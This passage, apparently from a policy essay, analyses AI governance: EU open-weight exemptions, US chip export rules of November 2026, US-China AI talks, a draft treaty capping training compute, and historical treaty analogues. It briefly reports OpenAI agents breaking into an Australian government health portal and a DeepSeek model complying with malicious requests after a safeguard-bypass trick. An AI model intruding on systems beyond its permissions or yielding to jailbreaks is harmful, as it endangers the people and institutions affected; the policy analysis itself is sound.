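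Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let everyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes. His argument holds for a model that is dangerous enough, because any exemption for open weights would allow the harm the law was meant to prevent. But it does not show that today's open models are that dangerous, and a rule that treated them all as if they were would take away a cheap product for little gain in safety.

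European law excuses developers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties, but only while the model poses no systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose such a risk. Unless the developer can rebut that presumption, it loses the exemption and takes on additional duties at the same time. A closed developer that crosses the threshold takes on only the additional duties, so an open-weight start-up has more reason to stay just below it.

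Many start-ups depend on open models instead of training their own. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than most start-ups would use to adapt a model. The law therefore places few obligations on them, but they would still suffer if the original developers stopped publishing weights. They might then have to pay for access to a closed model, possibly a competitor's, or turn to open models from countries with weaker rules.

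If dangerous abilities spread to cheap open models, rules for large developers will not cover most of the people who have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict controls on possessing such models, but think these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between states. They would rather invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models. This would shift the cost of prevention from open-weight developers to taxpayers and the owners of power grids and hospitals, and frontier companies would gain customers.

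## Compute limits and chip controls between states

A national law on frontier developers binds only the companies that the government can reach, so an American licence requirement does not cover a model trained in Hangzhou. Governments that worry about takeover can agree on limits that bind all of them, or one government can restrain its own developers whatever the others do. A government can also leave its own developers alone and deny a rival the chips, machines or models that the rival needs.

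People describe all of these measures as slowing AI down, but they shift the balance between the United States and China in different directions because the two countries have different strengths.

### Chips, algorithms, energy and open models

The United States has far more computing power than China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for extending America's lead, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to the paper, China has excellent researchers, plenty of data, and abundant cheap energy. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter controls, so it has a reason to choose figures that make controls look effective. But the American government takes a similar view of China's chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years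 behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter export controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. At that rate of improvement, an 11-fold advantage equals about 2.2 years of progress in algorithms.

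American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones today. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them in other countries, and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to the size of its largest training run, since many of its chips are used to serve customers.

The table shows how each kind of restraint affects these strengths.

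| Restraint | America's chips | China's energy and algorithms | Probable effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit on training computation | Useless for larger training runs, still useful for running models | Efficient algorithms get more out of the permitted computation | Narrows for new models |
| American limit alone | Partly idle | China keeps training | Narrows, then reverses |
| Chip denial | Fully used | Too few chips to use the energy, so algorithms matter more | Widens, unless China builds its own chips |

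Open-weight models complicate all three. A limit on American companies alone would send more customers to Chinese open models, and no treaty can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### The objection that China would win

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has also made clear that he does not want to share America's lead with China. The argument for this position is that if America holds back, China will take the lead and the world will be no safer. Bessent similarly said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead.

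If America paused alone, the objection would be largely right. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want superintelligence development stopped everywhere, but even they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if America paused. It could take longer, because Chinese companies would have nobody to copy, but they would still end up in the lead.

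The objection is weaker against a restraint that also binds China. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze. The United States would give up only the chance to extend its lead over China, which would lose the chance to catch up.

After a one-year freeze, America would still have most of the world's advanced chips and could immediately train larger models than China. After a ten-year freeze, China might have built the chip industry it now lacks. An American government might therefore prefer a short freeze and a Chinese government a long one, even if both thought the two equally safe.

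Some people may still expect China to cheat on compute limits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. On their assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, while 1,000 would need more than three years. A project small enough to escape notice would therefore be slow, though better algorithms would speed it up.

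Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Until reliable versions exist, a treaty would need inspectors inside the data centres. The fear of cheating is reasonable, and better verification could reduce it, but verification cannot settle how long a freeze should last.

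### Cooperating with China while denying it chips

The third step of Amodei's plan is for the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He opposes a pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

The main argument for the combination is that a larger lead leaves more time for caution. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend at most six months on extra precautions before Chinese models catch up. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects that in a close race, companies would release models without enough testing and governments would delay regulation for fear of falling behind.

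Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse rather than takeover, but they give some reason to worry about which country leads in AI.

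The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports the argument. When two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, capped at 1, which is full safety. With enmity at 0.4, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.4 gives full safety. But if the leader doubles its lead by denying its rival chips, and the rival's resentment raises enmity to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.5.

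If America uses its lead to take precautions while China keeps going, the lead disappears. Yet in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, America is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is still growing. America can be cautious and keep its lead only if China cooperates by slowing down too.

### What China would be accepting

Anthropic openly calls a lead over China a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The policy is therefore meant to shift advantage from China to the United States as well as to improve safety.

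China might refuse a package that combines chip controls with safety cooperation. Suppose China expects 40 percent of the benefits of AI in an unrestrained race but only 25 percent under the package, and that the package cuts the risk of takeover to 5 percent. By the acceptance condition, China would agree only if it estimated the risk without the package at about 41 percent or more.

That calculation makes the package look unacceptable to China by comparing it with a race without controls. But America intends to keep the controls whether or not China cooperates. If China expects a 25 percent share either way, it should welcome an agreement that reduces the risk and leaves its share unchanged.

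China may still not agree, for two reasons. First, its government could treat the controls as temporary and withhold the safety cooperation America wants, in the hope of getting chips in return. Second, a joint slowdown might reduce China's share further if China was counting on better algorithms to make up for its lack of chips. China would then have good reason to join talks and report accidents, but to refuse limits on its own developers.

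Chinese officials have long rejected the controls. In January 2025, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. At a Shanghai AI conference that July, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both objections concern how access to AI is distributed, and neither denies that AI is dangerous.

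Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. It adds that claims in China that the controls are futile seem to come from officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy. That may be so, but executives who want to buy more chips also have a reason to stress how badly they need them.

The controls might also encourage China to become self-sufficient in chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's own chips will challenge the lead of America and its allies, and notes that China's main chip programmes began years before the controls. If Anthropic is wrong, the controls would fail to secure the lasting lead they were meant to, and America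 would lose its leverage once China caught up.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The American government tightened its controls in mid-November, a few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the new rule would stop companies from evading the restrictions through data centres in other countries. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asia on American chips that they could not legally import.

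A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 H100s. That limit equals 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

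750 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit could therefore train about one such model a year, while its American competitors train much larger ones.

The rule also covers chips that are already in use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must get authorisation if it later starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. This makes the controls harder to evade, but data centres in countries that have no part in the dispute bear the cost of checking who owns each customer.

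None of this limits what American companies may train. If the main danger is a takeover by an American model, the rule does little to prevent it directly. It might help indirectly by giving those companies more time, if they use it for safety work.

### What the US–China channel had produced by December

The two governments have made less progress on cooperation. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council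 writes "AI".

On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States and China had exchanged views at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. A hotline requires agreement on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI or a market crash would count as an incident.

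In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for reporting incidents to each other. A likely case would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents did to an Australian government health portal. If the agent's home government had no way to explain the accident, the other government might take it for an attack.

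In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this in a television interview, and VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

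By the end of November, the visible results were some technical talks, a planned channel and an unwritten pledge. None limits the training of models or requires either country to give up chips or time. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". The two governments found it easy to agree where neither expected to lose its position, as the shared-interest argument predicts.

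Even the pledge could lead to a dispute over advantage if anyone tried to enforce it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A rule requiring a person to approve each decision would remove some of that speed. The pledge limits neither army much as long as nobody defines which decisions it covers.

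Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to approve talks. Both remarks fit Amodei's claim that a larger lead helps, at least on the American side. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

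### A draft treaty that would bind everyone

A limit on all states would look quite different from present policy. The 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues includes a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. The draft borrows from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as did an earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The newer draft is specific enough to show who would gain or lose from each part.

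The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs are unrestricted. At the chip prices used for the domestic thresholds, a run at the upper limit costs about $1.4 million and one at the lower limit about $14,000. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly three times the upper limit, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

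The limit would therefore freeze existing models and cap new ones, so American companies would keep the best models in existence and nobody could legally train an equally good replacement with current methods. Scher and colleagues nevertheless admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". America would keep much of its current advantage but lose the further advantage that its chips would have given it in a race.

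A second ban, on research into better training methods, keeps the compute limit from weakening. If algorithms continued to improve threefold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present run of 10²⁶ FLOP after a little more than four years. Developers skilled at working with few chips would benefit most from these improvements, and Chinese companies have a lot of experience doing so. The research ban therefore blocks one way China might have caught up, as well as a route to dangerous AI.

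Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. America would have to declare the most chips and admit inspectors to the most buildings, but its companies could still serve more customers than their Chinese competitors.

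China would gain most from the trade rules. The draft sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members, so China could buy chips that American law now denies it. But sales of chipmaking machines need the consent of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and each can block a decision. The United States could therefore let China buy chips while still preventing it from making the best ones itself.

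The council could also limit how many chips factories produce each year. That would hurt Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The draft proposes that Taiwan follow the treaty without signing it, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Because the council needs unanimity, a government that likes the existing limit can veto a new one. If China caught up with America's old models and wanted a higher limit, America could refuse, and China could do the same if the positions were reversed. Surprise inspections of suspected sites also need the council's unanimous approval, so either great power could block one on its own territory, although each would continue to watch the other with satellites and spies.

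| Provision | United States | China | Other members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Keeps the best old models, cannot use more chips to improve on them | Cannot match those models, but stops falling behind | Can reach the limit cheaply, but need two powers' approval | Face pressure, and possibly force, if they exceed it |
| Declared chips | Most to declare | Fewer to declare | Few to declare | May not own large clusters |
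| Chip sales | Regains Chinese customers | Regains access | Approval presumed | Denial presumed |
| Chipmaking machines | Can block sales | Can block sales | Need the council's consent | Denial presumed |
| Executive council | Veto | Veto | May be invited to discuss | No role |

The draft shifts the burden of export controls from China to countries that stay outside the treaty. At first, non-members could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, but the commentary says members could forbid this too. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement, in which members restrict outsiders' access to powerful hardware and receive technical help with their own AI systems. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project.

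Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty, but they believe leaders who understood the risk would find the political will. Understanding the risk may be enough to make both governments want some treaty. However, the drafters describe many of their numbers as guesses, and each guess favours somebody. A government that sincerely wanted to prevent takeover could still spend years negotiating the training limit or the right to buy chipmaking machines.

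### Countries that are neither leader nor rival

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, but they want access to computing power. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set different limits on chip purchases for different countries. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips fairly freely. Most other countries, including India, the Gulf monarchies and nearly all of Africa, could each buy only about 50,000 advanced chips over three years unless they made special arrangements. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none.

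The US AI Diffusion rule shows how a measure aimed at one rival can also rank every other country. Countries in the middle tier had not threatened anyone, but the limit made them less attractive places to build data centres than countries in the top tier. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, when it issued a new one.

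A shorter list of countries replaced the tiers. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, and the November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because American officials see a higher risk of chips being passed on to China from there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, although monthly reports must be filed.

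An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can get chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one. If applications take months, customers have a reason to choose the American supplier. The exemption may make sense for security, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but it gives them an advantage over local companies in the countries that lost access.

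India's government treats access to computing power as a matter of fairness. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Narendra Modi said that governing AI includes ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. The government also subsidises the use of AI chips by Indian researchers and companies. The end of the tiers removed a limit on these plans, but an Indian company that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers now comes under the November rule.

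The Gulf states have money and energy, and have bargained with Washington for chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. In return, the Emirates promised to align their security rules with America's so that chips would not reach other countries. Countries that get chips through such deals depend on staying on good terms with the American government.

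African governments start with far less computing power. In a declaration in Kigali in April 2025, they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, partly to pay for computing infrastructure. Export licences matter less to countries that cannot yet afford a large data centre, but they may matter a great deal once those countries can afford one.

A common training limit would appeal to countries such as India, Kenya and the Emirates. Their national research programmes could afford the $1.4 million cost of a run at the draft treaty's upper limit, and no American company could legally train a larger new model. But American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, so either side could block it, and the country that wanted to train the model would have no vote on raising the limit.

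## Unequal treaties and ways to compensate the losers

A country with no vote on a training limit might still accept the limit if the treaty offers something else the country wants or if staying outside would be worse. States have signed unequal agreements before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred other members from having them. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States. Under the Montreal Protocol, poor countries agreed to give up cheap refrigerants that rich countries had used for decades.

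### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its civilian reactors. In return, Article IV affirms its right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for members that have the technology to share it. Article VI obliges all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

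Non-nuclear states got more from Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers access to peaceful nuclear technology, than from Article VI, which calls for disarmament negotiations but sets no deadline. All five nuclear states recognized by the treaty still have their weapons. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) says that the treaty's restrictions improved global security but also created lasting inequalities, which have become more contentious over time. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

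The NPT has survived this resentment, however. Nearly every country belongs to it, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Some people think the NPT failed anyway. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent, but *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon opinion piece, replies that the NPT's record is the main argument against one. The treaty began with five recognised nuclear states, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The piece credits American power with most of the restraint that did occur, arguing that allies such as South Korea and Japan went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. It adds that AI has already spread too far, citing Chinese hackers' use of an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

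The count of four is less damaging than it looks, because three of the four countries never accepted the treaty's terms, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty came into force. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, so today's total of nine is a fairly good result, though nobody knows how much of it the treaty caused. Free Beacon is probably right about the American guarantees, but a guarantee is itself compensation, since it gives a state protection in return for going without a weapon. The record therefore suggests that unequal treaties need generous side payments, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

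An AI treaty would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) if it let today's leaders keep their most capable models and stopped everyone else from building equals. But a treaty that restrained only the followers would miss much of the danger, because an AI takeover could begin in the leading company's own data centre, whereas nuclear weapons do not launch themselves. Inspections would also be harder than under the NPT, because AI chips have many more civilian uses than bomb-grade uranium and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

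### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit each country's total battleship tonnage. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

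Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent if pressed, so the American negotiators held out. In return for accepting the lower figure, Japan kept a new battleship that the Americans had wanted scrapped, and the powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made an attack on Japan harder.

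Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, thought the ratio was a good deal compared with an arms race, in which America could outbuild Japan. Many of his officers compared it with equality instead, and considered it an insult.

The officers eventually won. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan close to 70 percent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Nationalists were furious, and one of them shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan demanded equality in new talks, walked out when the others refused, and began building the largest battleships in history.

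The ratio gave Japanese militarists a grievance, but it was only one cause of the treaty's collapse. Japan had conquered Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, and its government might have abandoned naval limits whatever the terms. Before it collapsed, the treaty had saved all five powers a great deal of money.

A limit on each country's AI chips would be much like the 1922 tonnage limits. Both rank countries by a quantity that outsiders can measure, and both encourage competition in whatever is left unlimited. Navies competed in cruisers after 1922, and developers would compete in algorithms under a chip limit. But the shared dangers in 1922 were expense and war between the countries, not losing control of the weapons themselves. The case is therefore better evidence of whether a rising power will tolerate a low rank than of whether fear of a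 common catastrophe would persuade it to accept one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The thinning of the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light, is the closest of these cases to a common danger. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to reduce CFC use, and they later decided to end it.

Poor countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer but had the most to lose from a ban on CFCs, because they wanted cheap refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person each year delay each reduction by ten years, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990, rich countries agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

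Several features made the fund's promises believable. It pays for particular projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, so a country receives money as it gives up CFCs. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. The amended protocol also states that poor countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology, which gives them an excuse to stop complying if the money stops. Members may not trade in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which penalizes those countries for staying out.

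Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. There was some cheating. Scientists later traced an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC partly to eastern China, but emissions fell again after the discovery.

The ozone treaty is encouraging for people who hope for an AI treaty, because unequal duties and money brought in countries that equal duties would have kept out. AI would be harder. CFCs had affordable substitutes and gave nobody military power, while a government that stops building advanced AI may have no substitute for what it gives up. A grace period was also fairly safe for ozone, because ten more years of refrigerators in poor countries added only gradually to the damage. But a latecomer given ten more years to develop AI could build the system the treaty is meant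 to prevent.

### Promises by a party that is gaining power

Japan left the naval treaty when its government thought the country could do better without it. A leader in AI might likewise break its promise to compensate other countries. If an agreement stops the followers but lets the leader keep growing stronger, the leader may have no reason to pay by the time payments are due.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how this problem can lead to war even if neither side hides anything. A rising state would like to promise moderation, but no court can enforce the promise, so its rival expects it to use its new strength. Even if the rival does not expect to be attacked, it may attack early to avoid the terms it would have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Fearon thinks a Russian promise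 not to do so would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to a race towards superintelligence and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state achieves it. An agreement can fail for the same reason without a war if the follower keeps racing.

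Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the condition for failure exactly. Two parties divide a benefit in each period. Let B be the total value of the benefits over time, M₁ and M₂ what each party could secure for itself by force, and δ the weight they give to the next period compared with the present one. If party 1 is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

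The left-hand side is how much party 1's power increases from one period to the next, and the right-hand side is what the two parties would save by avoiding a fight. If the increase is larger than the saving, party 1 cannot credibly promise enough to satisfy party 2, even if it hands over everything available in the current period.

The invented example from earlier roughly illustrates this. Without an agreement, the leader expects 48 and the follower 32, while an agreement that cuts the risk of takeover to 5 percent raises their combined payoff to 95. Suppose the agreement requires the follower to close its best laboratories, after which the leader could take 70 whatever it had promised. That is 22 more than the leader expects without an agreement, but the agreement adds only 15 to the combined payoff. The follower can therefore count on only 95 − 70 = 25, less than the 32 it expects from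 racing, so it refuses. Promising the follower 40 does not help, because it knows the leader will have no reason to keep the promise.

If the leader pays the missing 7 points in advance from its existing wealth, the follower can accept. The leader still ends up with 63, much better than 48. This works only if the leader cannot take the payment back.

Smaller steps can help too. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which each concession makes the recipient stronger and leads to further demands. In this model, the states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. Fighting can break out when one concession causes a sudden jump in power, such as when an army gains a mountain pass. In Powell's version, if the states are patient and a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the jump must raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage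 points for fighting to break out. Automating AI research might cause a jump of that size, and an agreement that had seemed stable for years could then fail within months.

Ukraine's history is a warning about giving up strength in return for promises. In the 1990s it sent the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, which promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Moscow had always controlled the launch codes, so it is uncertain how much protection Ukraine gave up, but nearly all governments will know what happened.

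Courts make the problem much smaller within a country. A company that grows rich under a national law still has to pay its taxes. The problem is most serious between states, and it would extend to companies only if they became stronger than their own governments.

### Sharing benefits and model access

Benefit sharing means helping other countries get the economic and social benefits of AI. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. Leaders can share what developers need to build AI, such as chips, data and training; they can share access to finished models; or they can share the money that AI brings in.

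*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international bargain in which member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep dangerous capabilities away from states outside the agreement. The shared benefits are meant to compensate members for accepting the other two commitments. Members that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan that would also require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

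O'Keefe says the benefits should make recipients better off but should not let a state keep assets such as chips and model weights after leaving the agreement. Meeting both requirements is hard, as the table shows.

| What the leader shares | Can the leader take it back? | Value to a recipient that breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, power lines, medicines | Not easily | Indirect, since money can buy chips |
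| Use of a model on the leader's servers | Yes, at any time | Little after access ends, unless it has used the answers to train a copy |
| Computing time in the leader's data centres | Yes | Little after access ends |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Not without controls built into them | High |
| Model weights | No | High |

The leader's ability to withdraw benefits protects it if a recipient cheats, but leaves the recipient exposed if the leader changes its mind. A country that runs its hospitals on an American AI model, for example, is in a weak position if the US government threatens to turn it off. Dennis and colleagues warn that leaders could use such dependence to coerce recipients, and that a country that had planned around promised benefits might end up more vulnerable than before. Leaders could also impose new trade controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through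 the market, then offer to relax them as a favour.

A country that receives chips or model weights keeps them, so it needn't trust the leader, but the leader has to trust it not to misuse them. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country could similarly use shared chips to train a dangerous model.

Cloud companies could reduce this danger by checking that customers are not using shared computing power to train high-risk models. Chips might someday also contain controls that prevent certain uses, but Dennis and colleagues say that these need much more research. They also point out that outside monitoring limits a country's freedom to use AI in its own way, and that freedom may be why it wanted the chips.

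Sharing technology can also encourage racing. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and follower. The follower then has a better chance of winning, so it may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money instead avoids or at least weakens this effect, because it makes losing less painful without making winning easier.

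Cash, power lines and medicines come out best in the table because the recipient gets them at once and can keep them, and they add little to its ability to build dangerous AI. Dennis and colleagues also recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications for health, farming and public services. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, so many people cannot use even a free model properly.

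Subsidised model access would also be worth something to poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month ($240 a year) everywhere, while average annual income in the poorest countries was $1,145 or less. Free subscriptions for 10 million people would have cost $2.4 billion a year at that price. But a subsidy only compensates a country if it provides access the country would not otherwise have had. Prices have been falling, and most of the world can already download good models for free.

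China is both the country whose agreement matters most and the hardest to compensate. Kenya might be pleased with cheap access to American models and a better power grid, but China has its own models and power stations. It wants advanced chips, which of the benefits listed are the most likely to help it build a rival to the best American systems. Dennis and colleagues think a dominant United States might offer competitors restricted benefits to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests, though they expect greater political and security difficulties than with other countries.

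### A share of the leaders' profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity broadly. These are profits a company could earn only through a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The threshold could be a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. At 1 percent, a company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion in profit in a year, which no company has ever done.

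A promise to share a windfall is cheap as long as nobody knows who will win it. If five companies have an equal chance of winning and each promises to give away 20 percent, each gives up only 4 percent of the windfall on average. But the winner will owe the full 20 percent, and by then it will be rich enough to hire the best lawyers to get out of paying.

OpenAI's history suggests that this worry is reasonable. The company originally limited investors' returns and promised anything above the limit to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. It did so that October, and gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter of the company instead.

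A legally binding clause would be harder for a company to escape than a voluntary pledge, because it would be a contract under national law that a court could enforce. No court can force a superpower to keep its promises. The company's own government could still interfere, since it might prefer to spend the money at home. Dennis and colleagues give some reason to expect this, noting that only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

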